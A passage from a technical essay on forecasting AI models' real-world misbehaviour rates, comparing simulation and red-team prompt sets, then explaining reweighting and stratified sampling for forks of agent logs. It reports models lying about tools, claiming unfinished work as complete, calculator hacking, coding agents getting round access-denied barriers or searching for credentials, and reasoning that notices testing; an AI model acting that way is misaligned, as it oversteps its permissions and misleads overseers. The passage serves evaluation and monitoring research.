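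For seven of the nine categories, the rescaled estimate was within a factor of about 2.1 of the real rate, much closer than the raw figures. Most of this accuracy seems to come from GPT-5.2's real rates, though. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 gave a closer figure than rescaling in five of the nine categories.

The ratio of selected to real failures also varied between models. For hate, it fell from about 1,030 for GPT-5 to 420 for GPT-5.1 and 120 for GPT-5.2. One plausible reason is that developers fix known failures first, which lowers the failure rate on a set of those failures faster than the rate in real use.

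Refitting the formula to the published rates gives a negative slope in two categories, about −0.6 for violent wrongdoing and −1 for sexual content. In these categories, the models that failed on more of the selected prompts had failed less in real use. GPT-5.4 failed on more of the sexual-content prompts than GPT-5.2 had, so the formula predicted that the real rate would fall to 53.9 per 100,000, but it rose to 110.2.

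The estimates were far too low where GPT-5.4 had no failures on the selected prompts. For non-violent wrongdoing, Williams and colleagues had added half a failure, which produced a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, a sixteenth of the real rate. For extremism, none of the three earlier models had failed on any prompt either, so there were no failures to fit.

### Forecasting the direction of change

Developers may mainly want to know whether a new model will misbehave more or less than the last one. Nine categories and three successive releases give 27 comparisons.

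| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5× | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5× | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The simulation's whole advantage comes from the large changes. Without the three extremism ties mentioned earlier, it scores 9 out of 10 on these changes, compared with 7 out of 10. The comparisons also reuse the same categories across releases, so they provide less evidence than 13 independent trials would.

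A uniform sample is also better for finding failures that nobody has seen before. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so it could not have been in a set built from older models' failures. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an automated audit of the simulated replies would have caught it before release. This is one fairly common behaviour, and they describe the result as limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

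### How good the rate forecasts were

The simulation forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates better than the rescaled Challenging Prompts did in 6 of 9 categories. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the failure counts later observed. They then tested the average difference in score by reversing the signs of the nine category differences in every possible combination. Of the 512 combinations, 24 gave an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed one, so p = 0.0469.

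That result is not confirmatory, because Williams and colleagues revised their forecasts after seeing the real rates. The forecasts from before the release won in 7 of 9 categories (p = 0.135). The researchers then found a mistake in their calculation for Challenging Prompts. Correcting it strengthened the baseline, and the revised forecasts won in 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.0059).

About 97% of the simulation's net advantage over the rescaling comes from three categories where the rescaling broke down: non-violent wrongdoing, extremism and sexual content. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the selected prompts in the first two, and the fitted slope for sexual content was negative. In the other six categories, where the rescaling worked, the simulation's gains and losses nearly cancel, so the two methods were about equally accurate.

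Across all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's real rates would continue. It was closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Two large misses account for much of this. It forecast 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, when the real figure was 322 and GPT-5.2's had been 268, and its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. Its forecast was best for lying about tools, where it predicted 198 per 100,000 and the real rate rose from 65 to 207.

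Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5×, and in only 3 of the other 9. But this split favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least 1.5× in every category in the first group. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be, so the result for all 20 is the fairer test of accuracy. The simulation can still be useful as a warning, since a forecast of no change can never predict a rise.

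OpenAI reports a median forecast error of 1.5× across all three releases, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 per 100,000.

### Errors from the mix and errors from restoration

As described earlier, Williams and colleagues split the forecast error by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's. Written as ratios, the two parts multiply to give the whole:

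forecast / real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on its own) × (rate on its own / real rate)

The first ratio on the right is the prefix fidelity error, which comes from the mix of conversations. The second is the environment fidelity error, which comes from restoration.

Restoration contributed more than the mix to the worst errors. Since the mix alone was never off by more than about 2.5×, restoration must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected.

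The latest GPT-5.2 conversations in the study date from 31 January 2026, almost six weeks before the GPT-5.4 measurements began. More recent conversations might have reduced the error from the mix of conversations. In the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during those deployments.

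Choosing conversations because of their past failures had a far larger effect than either source of error. It inflated the raw rate by a factor of up to 1,230, while the worst forecast from a uniform sample was off by a factor of 21.

### WildChat

Conversations can be unrepresentative even when nobody selected them for failure. WildChat is a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each.

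WildChat conversations differ a great deal from current use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, predictions based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

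Estimates from old, volunteered chats can be much more accurate than those from the raw Challenging Prompts, because being out of date matters much less than having been picked for failure. By the covariance identity, the error depends on how closely selection follows the chance of failure, and a person's willingness to share a chat in 2023 has little to do with whether GPT-5.4 will fail in it.

Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for behaviour typical of agents, which its short chats rarely call for. With a slightly larger set of models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In six categories related to agentic work, such as lying about tools and claiming unfinished work as complete, they report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Their average error across all the misalignment categories is only 3.6×,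 so the two figures must use different kinds of average, and a few very large errors probably explain the higher one.

Very different starting points can produce nearly the same ranking of models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and compared the results with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating conversations meant to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both sets, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This comparison used overall scores for models that differed widely, whereas Challenging Prompts failed on single categories and successive releases. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common, minor failures may drive both rankings, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious ones.

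### Coding agents

OpenAI has extended the simulation to its internal coding agents. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it took 54,218 past coding tasks, kept everything before the final turn, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra each complete that turn with simulated tools. A monitor rated 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's at severity 3 or above, a fall of 53%. The share of tasks with milder flags fell by 30%, from 19.5% to 13.6%.

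The system card also includes tests that start just after an agent meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error. Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, a fall of 70%. Most of these cases involve low stakes, so the milder flags in the simulation are the closer comparison, although the two measures count different behaviours. An evaluator who had seen only the barrier tests would probably have expected a larger improvement in everyday work than the simulation showed. They would also have missed that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

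In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. Excluding every task where either model's reasoning mentioned this gives a similar fall in severe flags, 57%. The sample is also limited to tasks whose files and conversation OpenAI could recover.

None of these studies forked long agent runs from states that a monitor had flagged. In the chat study, OpenAI selected prompts by earlier models' failures and regenerated one reply. In the coding studies, it did not select runs by their flags, and it regenerated only the final turn, so the new agent inherited every earlier decision from the old one. These studies would miss errors that build up over many turns. They would also miss very rare failures, for which Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling.

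A direct test would fork the same agent from flagged states and from randomly chosen states in the same logs, run every fork to the end, and compare both failure rates with the rate in complete runs. In the running example, 1,000 forks from each group would produce about 91 failures from the flagged states and four from the random ones.

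## Reweighting forks by the probability of selection

Forks from flagged states produce many failures but overstate the failure rate. Forks from randomly chosen states give the right rate on average but produce few failures. If evaluators know the probability that each state was selected, they can combine both kinds of fork in one unbiased estimate by weighting each fork in inverse proportion to that probability.

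### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

A fork from state s gets the weight 1/e(s), where e(s) is the probability that evaluators choose s. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, describe a weight as the number of members of the population that a sampled member represents. If evaluators choose a state with probability 0.02, its fork has a weight of 50 and represents 50 states in the log.

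Let I(s) be 1 if the evaluators choose state s and 0 if they don't, and let Y(s) be 1 if the fork from s fails and 0 if it succeeds. The estimator that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952 is

(1/N) × Σ I(s)Y(s) / e(s)

It takes two lines to prove that this is unbiased:

E[I(s)Y(s) / e(s)] = e(s)h(s) / e(s) = h(s)

E[estimate] = (1/N) × Σ h(s) = overall failure rate

Dividing by e(s) works only if the evaluators know e(s) and every state that could lead to failure has a selection probability above zero, a condition called coverage. A state that the evaluators can never choose adds nothing to the sum, and reweighting can't correct for that.

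The first line also multiplies e(s) by h(s), which is valid only if the choice of a state and the outcome of its fork are independent, given the state. A fresh fork meets this condition even if the evaluators chose the state because its logged run failed, but a pilot fork whose outcome influenced the choice does not. If the weights rely on a few recorded traits, as they did when correcting for the red-teamer's picks, the condition must hold among all states that share those traits, which is much harder to satisfy.

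### Adding a random 2% of unflagged states

Suppose the evaluators in the running example fork all 1,830 flagged states once, and also fork each of the 98,170 unflagged states with probability 2%. Flagged forks have a weight of 1 and unflagged forks a weight of 50. About 166 flagged forks fail, as before. Of the roughly 1,963 unflagged forks, 4.64 fail on average, so the expected estimate is

(166 × 1 + 4.64 × 50) / 100,000 = 0.398%

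This is the true rate. When evaluators draw states independently and fork each one once, the standard error is approximately the square root of the summed squared weights of the failed forks, divided by N:

√(166 × 1² + 4.64 × 50²) / 100,000 = 0.108 percentage points

The unflagged forks account for about 99% of that variance, although they produce fewer than 3% of the failures. Each additional unflagged failure raises the estimate by 0.05 points, an eighth of the true rate. The table shows what the evaluators would report for different numbers of unflagged failures, with the flagged failures held at 166.

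| Unflagged forks that fail | Chance | Estimated failure rate | Calculated standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.166% | 0.013 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.266% | 0.072 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.366% | 0.101 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.416% | 0.113 |
| 8 | 5% | 0.566% | 0.142 |

The first row is the most dangerous because its estimate is far too low but looks the most precise. Evaluators who see no unflagged failures should report an upper limit instead of relying on the calculated standard error. Zero failures in 1,963 forks is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.15% among unflagged states, which would add about 150 failures to the 166.

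*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same imbalance in checking a language model's labels. Wrongly flagged items are easy to count because the flagged group is small, but missed items make up a few percent of a much larger group, so a random check of that group finds mostly correct labels. The paper recommends checking both groups and concentrating the checks of unflagged items where misses are most likely.

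Reweighting removes the bias, but it doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. If the evaluators had drawn all 3,793 forks uniformly from the log, the standard error would have been 0.102 points, slightly lower than the mixed design's 0.108. But the mixed design produces about 171 failures to study instead of 15. A different split between flagged and unflagged states would improve its precision.

### The normalised form

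The Hájek estimator, from 1971, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of states:

Σ I(s)Y(s)/e(s) / Σ I(s)/e(s)

Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, explain that the Hájek estimate is only approximately unbiased but often has a lower variance. Its variance is lower, for instance, when the outcomes are all close to their average. If every fork failed, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would vary by about 2 points around 100%, because the number of unflagged states drawn is random, and could easily come out at 102%. The Hájek estimate would always be 100%. When failures are as rare as in the running example, the two estimates are nearly the same.

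Datta and Polson retell a story by the statistician Basu about how badly an unbiased estimate can go wrong. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants and plans to weigh Sambo, a typical one, and multiply by 50. His statistician insists on a random draw in which Sambo has a 99% chance of selection and the other 49 elephants share the remaining 1% equally. If the draw picks Sambo, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is barely more than Sambo's own weight. If it picks Jumbo, the largest, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimates average out to the correct total over many draws, but the owner makes only one. With the Hájek form, he would multiply the weight of whichever elephant he drew by 50.

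For forks, the Hájek form is most useful when some states can't be restored. Shen and colleagues lost about a quarter of their runs this way. If the evaluators lose a quarter of both the flagged and the unflagged states they chose, and still divide by 100,000, they get 0.299% instead of 0.398%. The Hájek form still gives 0.398%, because the lost states drop out of both sums. This works only if the states that can't be restored are no more or less dangerous than the others.

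### Effective sample size

Uneven weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is a fork's weight, and the sums run over all the forks. In the running example, the formula gives about 2,040 for the 3,793 forks. But it uses only the weights, not the outcomes. Most of the failures have small weights, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 3,400 uniformly drawn forks.

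The same formula is more informative when applied to the failed forks alone. The 171 failures have an effective number of 13.5, which implies a relative standard error of 1/√13.5, or 27%. This matches the standard error of 0.108 percentage points on a rate of 0.398%.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of a reweighted estimate into a part due to how rarely failures appear in the sample and a part due to how uneven their weights are. In the example, forks chosen by the mixed design fail 11 times as often as they would in a uniform sample, but the uneven weights reduce the effective number of failures by a factor of nearly 13. The mixed design is therefore slightly less precise than uniform sampling.

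### What trimming large weights costs

A few large weights cause most of the noise, so analysts often cap them, a practice called trimming. The table shows the expected results in the running example.

| Largest weight allowed | Horvitz–Thompson estimate | Its standard error (points) | Hájek estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no trimming) | 0.398% | 0.108 | 0.398% |
| 25 | 0.282% | 0.055 | 0.55% |
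| 10 | 0.212% | 0.024 | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.171% | 0.012 | 4.5% |

Trimming the weights brings back the selection bias they were meant to remove. It makes the Horvitz–Thompson estimate too low, because each unflagged failure now represents too few states. It makes the Hájek estimate too high, because the flagged states regain their excess influence. Trimming also shrinks the standard error, so the biased estimate looks more reliable.

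A mild cap of about 41 still lowers the root-mean-square error of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate from 0.108 to 0.098 points. But to find that cap, the evaluators would need to know how many failures the unflagged states produce, which is what they are trying to estimate.

It is safer to avoid large weights in the first place by giving unflagged states a higher selection probability. If the evaluators fork 4% of the unflagged states instead of 2%, the weights are 25 without any trimming. The estimate stays unbiased and its standard error falls to 0.077 points, but this requires about 1,960 more forks.

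### Weights fixed by design and weights estimated afterwards

The 2% in the running example is exact because the evaluators chose it and applied it with a random number generator. Corbin and colleagues recommend the same approach for the hospital software described earlier, where the record lacks the results of tests that doctors skip after a warning. One could estimate how often doctors ignore warnings and weight the remaining results accordingly, but whether a doctor ignores a warning probably depends on unrecorded facts about the patient.

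Corbin and colleagues therefore proposed withholding a small share of the warnings at random. If the software withholds 5% of them, each test whose warning was withheld gets a weight of 20. In their simulations, this recovered the software's true accuracy at every warning threshold they tried, although the estimates became noisier as the withheld share shrank.

When nobody has randomised the selection, evaluators have to estimate the weights from recorded traits. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how well this works in a case where they knew the true result. They studied tests of whether a language model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", reflects how it reaches its answers. Some researchers run these tests only on problems the model originally solved, which selects on the outcome.

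Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic problems, then changed one intermediate value and checked whether the model gave the correct new answer. GLM-5.3 did so on 50.7% of all 1,000 problems, but on 58.1% of the 515 it originally solved. This 7.4-point gap follows the same covariance identity as the error from flagging. The other three models that made mistakes on the original problems also had positive gaps, of 1.6 to 6.0 points, but only one of these gaps was statistically significant.

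They then tried to recover the 50.7% from the 515 solved problems alone. They estimated each problem's chance of being solved from its number of operations, and weighted the problem by the inverse of that chance. With a smooth curve relating operations to success, the estimate fell only to 56.4%, which removes 23% of the gap. With a separate success rate for each number of operations, it fell to 55.5%, which removes 34%.

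The weights looked fine, with a maximum of 3.83 and an effective sample size of 472 out of 515. The correction failed because problems with the same number of operations still differed in ways that affected both results. Among problems with seven or eight operations, for example, the solved ones still scored 8.5 points higher than the whole group. A high effective sample size shows that the weights are fairly even, but doesn't show that they are correct.

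Pan and Pan could see the failure only because they had also tested the unsolved problems. Evaluators who fork only flagged states can't make that check. Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems with a single recorded trait, so the 23% and 34% don't predict how well a richer set of traits would work for agent logs. But agent runs differ in many more ways than arithmetic problems do, so there is little reason to expect estimated weights to work well by default.

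### Doubly robust estimation

Evaluators can also use a prediction of h(s). Suppose a cheap model reads all 100,000 states and predicts a failure chance m(s) for each. The doubly robust estimator starts from the average prediction and uses the forks to correct it:

(1/N) × Σ m(s) + (1/N) × Σ I(s)[Y(s) − m(s)] / ê(s)

Here ê(s) is the selection probability that the evaluators use, which may differ from the true e(s). The bias is

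(1/N) × Σ [e(s)/ê(s) − 1] × [h(s) − m(s)]

Each term in the bias multiplies an error in the selection probability by an error in the prediction. The bias is zero if either the probabilities or the predictions are exactly right, and usually small if both are slightly wrong. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) applies the method to language model tests whose observations come in related groups, as several forks from the same run would.

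Suppose half of the unflagged states in the 2% sample can't be restored, and the evaluators forget to adjust the weights. The true selection probability for unflagged states is then 1%, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate falls to 0.282%. Suppose also that the predicted average failure chance of unflagged states is 0.2%, when it is really 0.236%. Using the predictions for unflagged states and the forks for flagged ones gives an estimate of 0.362%. The doubly robust estimate is 0.380%, closer to the true 0.398% than either of the other two, provided the states that can't be restored are otherwise typical.

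This protection disappears when both models make large errors in the same states, because the product of the errors is then large. This happens, for example, if neither the selection model nor the predictor distinguishes quietly dangerous states from ordinary ones. A doubly robust estimate whose two models are trained on the same recorded traits is therefore less safe than its name implies.

If the evaluators fixed the weights by design, there is no bias to remove, and the predictor can only reduce noise. In the running example, even a perfect prediction of every h(s) would lower the standard error only from 0.108 to 0.104 points, because most of the noise comes from which forks happen to fail. Prediction helps more when a state's outcome is nearly certain, so that h(s) is close to 0 or 1. For rare failures, evaluators gain much more by using the predictor to decide which states to fork.

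### Adversarial starting points with unbiased results

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that testers can concentrate on dangerous starting situations and still get an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. They tested two kinds of simulated agent at DeepMind. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose and failed if it fell.

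The final humanoid agent typically failed once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely to learn which starts were dangerous from its failures alone. So Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on records of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which failed more often. They then drew starts from the natural distribution, kept each with a probability based on its predicted chance of failure, ran the agent from the starts they kept, and reweighted the outcomes.

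They proved that the best selection probability is proportional to the square root of the failure chance h. A start that is four times as likely to fail should be twice as likely to enter the sample. Selecting in proportion to h itself would be ideal if each start always led to the same outcome. But when the same start can lead to either success or failure, this gives safe starts such large weights that the benefit vanishes. The table shows the standard error under different selection rules in the running example, with 3,793 forks drawn with replacement.

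| Selection probability proportional to | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| A constant (uniform sampling) | 0.102 |
| h(s) | 0.102 |
| √h(s) | 0.062 |
| √h(s), with quietly dangerous states mistaken for ordinary ones | 0.079 |

The last row shows that a flawed predictor can still help. The square root keeps the selection probabilities of ordinary-looking states fairly high, at about 3%, so a dangerous state among them doesn't get an enormous weight.

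Uesato and colleagues counted how many runs each method needed for a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three. They knew the true rates from millions of ordinary runs. For driving, their method needed 750 runs and uniform sampling needed 11,000. For the humanoid, their method needed 15,000 and uniform sampling needed 510,000.

The predictor reduced the median number of runs needed to find a single failure by a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. The fastest way to find one failure is to run the most dangerous start repeatedly. The saving is smaller when estimating a failure rate, because the sample must cover every kind of failure, including those from starts that look fairly safe.

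They also tried restarting agents from the situations where failures had occurred during training. This found no failures in one humanoid agent, because it had learned to handle those starts while still failing from others.

The main risk is that the predictor badly underestimates the chance of failure from some dangerous starts. The estimate remains unbiased because occasional huge overestimates balance the average, but in a limited sample it will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues note that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the chance of failure instead. For the humanoid, they also used a predictor that gives higher failure chances to unfamiliar starts. As a further safeguard, testers can run uniform sampling alongside and use its result if it finds several failures. At worst, this doubles the amount of testing.

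The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. That assumption was reasonable for versions of one agent from a single training process. It is less certain for a new language model, whose developers may have fixed the old failures and introduced different ones.

### Importance sampling for language models

Importance sampling means drawing from a deliberately skewed distribution and reweighting the results. Uesato and colleagues skewed the choice of starting situations, while more recent work on language models mostly keeps the starting text fixed and skews what the model writes next. Skewing the continuations could help evaluators estimate h(s) for a single state where failures are too rare to observe directly.

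In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from an altered version of a model that was more likely to produce harmful text. They weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. To maintain coverage, they can mix some of the original model's probabilities into the altered model's, which serves the same purpose as the random 2% of unflagged states in the running example.

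Their results also show that a single response per request can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely response, but it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times.

The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models. It also relies on another model to judge which responses are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies. Extending the method to agents would be hard because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the altered model makes each token in a response 1% less likely than the original does, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 23,000.

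Yang and colleagues studied even rarer events, with probabilities down to one in a billion. They adjusted a model to make the event more common while keeping it close to the original. For the rarest events in their simplest test, checking whether particular tokens appeared, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar models.

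The weights in a sample can't show whether it covers every route to failure. If the altered model almost never takes a route that the original model sometimes takes, the sample will probably contain no examples of it. Such an example would have had a very large weight, which would have lowered the effective sample size. Without it, the effective sample size looks adequate even though the sample misses that route.

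*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a similar problem with importance sampling over inputs. These methods search for text that makes a model produce a particular token. For the rarest tokens, they often find no such text and return an estimate of zero. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 10 million and the search succeeds one time in 100. An unbiased method could then return zero 99 times and 1 in 100,000 once, which averages to the true probability even though every individual estimate is wrong.

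Reweighting logged states avoids weights that multiply with each action, because the original agent continues each fork, so the fork has only one weight. An evaluator who forks an unflagged state with probability 2% gives that fork a weight of 50 whether the agent takes 10 more actions or 1,000.

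## Sampling flagged and unflagged states in separate strata

The reweighted design in the previous section forked all 1,830 flagged states and about 1,963 unflagged ones. It was slightly less precise than uniform sampling because too many of its forks went to flagged states. With 377 of the 3,793 forks on flagged states and 3,416 on unflagged ones, the standard error would have been 0.086 percentage points instead of 0.108. Neyman showed how to find the best division in the 1934 paper in which he criticised Gini and Galvani's sample.

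### The stratified estimator

The evaluators run the monitor over all the logged states so that each one has a score. They divide the states into strata by score, count the states in each stratum, draw some at random from each, and fork those. They then average the failure rates of the strata, weighting each by its share of the log:

estimate = Σ W_j × p̂_j

Here W_j is the share of all states in stratum j, and p̂_j is the share of that stratum's forks that fail. This amounts to Horvitz–Thompson weighting with the same weight for every fork in a stratum.

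Suppose the evaluators in the running example use two strata, flagged and unflagged. They fork 596 flagged states, of which 54 fail, and 5,404 unflagged states, of which 13 fail. The estimate is

1.83% × 54/596 + 98.17% × 13/5,404 = 0.402%

which is close to the true 0.398%. The estimate is unbiased however bad the monitor is, because the shares are exact counts and the draws within each stratum are random. A monitor that scored states by coin toss would cost precision but wouldn't distort the result. The draws do have to be random, though. Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, shows that there is no guarantee of unbiasedness if one instead picks the most representative member of each cluster by a fixed rule.

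With one fork per state, the variance of the estimate is approximately

Σ W_j² × p_j(1 − p_j) / n_j

where p_j is the true failure rate of stratum j and n_j is the number of forks from it. For a fixed total number of forks, Neyman's allocation makes this as small as possible by setting

n_j proportional to W_j × √(p_j(1 − p_j))

The square root is the standard deviation of a single fork's outcome. For flagged states it is 0.287, and multiplying by their share of 0.0183 gives 0.0053. For unflagged states it is 0.049, and multiplying by 0.9817 gives 0.0477. Flagged states should therefore get about 10% of the forks.

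The table shows what different divisions of 6,000 forks achieve. Simple random sampling from the whole log has a standard error of 0.081 points.

| Flagged forks | Unflagged forks | Expected failures | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (in proportion to the log) | 5,890 | 24 | 0.080 |
| 596 (best split) | 5,404 | 67 | 0.068 |
| 1,830 (every flagged state) | 4,170 | 176 | 0.075 |
| 2,500 | 3,500 | 235 | 0.081 |
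| 5,000 | 1,000 | 456 | 0.151 |

There are only 1,830 flagged states, so the last two designs fork some of them more than once. The last design produces the most failures but also the noisiest estimate, with nearly twice the standard error of random sampling. Evaluators who also want failures to study could reasonably fork every flagged state once, which yields 176 failures instead of 67 and still gives a lower standard error than random sampling.

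### Why flagged states get only a tenth of the forks

Unflagged states receive 90% of the budget, even though flagged states fail 38 times as often. Each stratum's share is proportional to its number of states multiplied by the standard deviation of their outcomes. When failure rates are low, the standard deviation is roughly proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so it is about six times as large among flagged states. There are 54 times as many unflagged states, so they receive about nine times (54/6) as much of the budget.

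The monitor's flags also cover only 42% of the expected failures, and extra forks of flagged states provide no information about the rest. With only 1,000 unflagged forks, the standard error would be 0.151 points even if the evaluators knew the failure rate of flagged states exactly.

Stratifying helps more when the monitor catches more of the failures. Every row below uses 1,830 flags and an overall failure rate of 0.398%. The second row is the perfect monitor from earlier. In the last two rows, the agent's failures are more concentrated than in the running example, where ordinary states account for a quarter of them.

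| Failures that start from flagged states | Best share of forks for flagged states | Standard error with 6,000 forks (points) | Forks needed to match 6,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 10% | 0.068 | 4,200 |
| 71% | 16% | 0.052 | 2,400 |
| 90% | 27% | 0.035 | 1,100 |
| 99% | 55% | 0.018 | 290 |

With the original monitor, stratifying reduces the number of forks needed by about 30%. This is worthwhile because it requires no extra runs, but measuring rare failures still takes many forks.

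### Choosing the split without knowing the failure rates

Neyman's rule depends on the failure rates of the strata, which the evaluators are trying to estimate. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested what happens when those rates are guesses. They estimated an image classifier's accuracy from a small number of labelled images, dividing the images into ten strata by predicted accuracy. When they allocated labels in proportion to stratum size, stratifying never did worse than simple random sampling, and on some tasks it was about ten times as efficient. Neyman's rule sometimes did worse than random sampling. On one dataset it assigned too few labels to images that the classifier was almost sure about, even though their results varied considerably. When they used predictions from a stronger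 model and corrected them against labelled data, Neyman's rule always matched or beat random sampling.

Proportional allocation is the recommended default. For rare failures it is safe but barely helps, because it removes only the variance that comes from differences between strata. In the running example that is 3.5% of the total variance, so the standard error falls from 0.081 to 0.080 points.

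The split doesn't have to be exactly optimal. Any number of flagged forks between 300 and 1,200 gives a standard error of about 0.070 points. If the evaluators guess that unflagged states fail a tenth as often as they do, the rule gives flagged states 26% of the forks and the standard error is 0.073. If they guess a hundredth of the true rate, the standard error rises to 0.090, which is worse than random sampling. If they guess zero, the rule assigns no forks to unflagged states.

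A small pilot round can easily produce that last guess, since 500 pilot forks of unflagged states have a 31% chance of showing no failures. Evaluators can guard against this by using the upper end of the pilot's confidence interval instead of the observed rate. For zero failures in 500 forks, the upper end is about 0.6%, which would give flagged states 6% of the next 6,000 forks, with a standard error of 0.069. Evaluators can also set a minimum number of forks for each stratum in advance. In the running example, a minimum of 3,500 unflagged forks would ensure the design is no worse than random sampling.

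Pooling the pilot forks with later ones can bias the estimate if the pilot results determined the number of later forks. Suppose the evaluators run 500 pilot forks of unflagged states, then add 500 more if none failed and 4,500 if any did. A pilot with no failures, which underestimates the failure rate, then makes up half of the final sample, while any other pilot makes up only a tenth. On average, the pooled failure rate of unflagged states is 12% too low. The evaluators can avoid this by estimating from the second round alone or by fixing each round's weight in advance.

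### Two-phase sampling

Scoring 100,000 long logs with a capable model can itself be expensive. Evaluators can reduce the expense with two-phase sampling, in which they score only a large random sample of states and then draw a smaller stratified sample from it to fork. The red-teamer's lottery described earlier used this kind of design, since she scored 5,000 random states before the draw.

The evaluators no longer know the exact share of each stratum and have to estimate it from the scored sample. If they score n′ states, this adds approximately

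(1/n′) × Σ W_j(p_j − p)²

to the variance, where p is the overall failure rate. Suppose they score 20,000 states in the running example and find 366 flagged ones. They fork all 366, along with 5,634 unflagged states. Uncertainty about the shares adds only 1.5% to the variance, and the standard error is 0.070 points, compared with 0.068 when they score the entire log. They have saved four-fifths of the scoring cost for almost nothing. The saving also makes it affordable to use a slower, better monitor, which could improve the estimate by more than the smaller sample costs.

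### Drawing by score within strata

A yes-or-no flag discards some of the information in the monitor's scores. Splitting the scores at all three thresholds in the earlier table gives four strata, and the best division of 6,000 forks among them lowers the standard error from 0.068 to 0.066 points. The gain is small because scores below the original threshold poorly separate dangerous states from ordinary ones. The lowest stratum still holds 700 of the 1,000 quietly dangerous states.

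Evaluators can also leave the strata wide and draw high-scoring states more often within each one. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, studied this combination for checking classifiers after release. If q_j(s) is the probability of picking state s on each draw from stratum j, and the stratum contains N_j states, the estimator is

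Σ W_j × (1/n_j) × Σ Y(s) / (N_j × q_j(s))

The inner sum runs over the draws from the stratum, and Y(s) is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the results below, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro set q_j(s) in proportion to the score raised to a power between 0.25 and 1. A lower power makes the draw more even. They allocated labels to each stratum in proportion to its size, reasoning that learning the variances for Neyman's rule would itself take many labels.

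They simulated the method on six datasets where they already knew every error. The table shows each design's efficiency, which is the mean squared error of simple random sampling divided by that of the design. A value of 2 means the design needs about half as many labels as simple random sampling for the same error.

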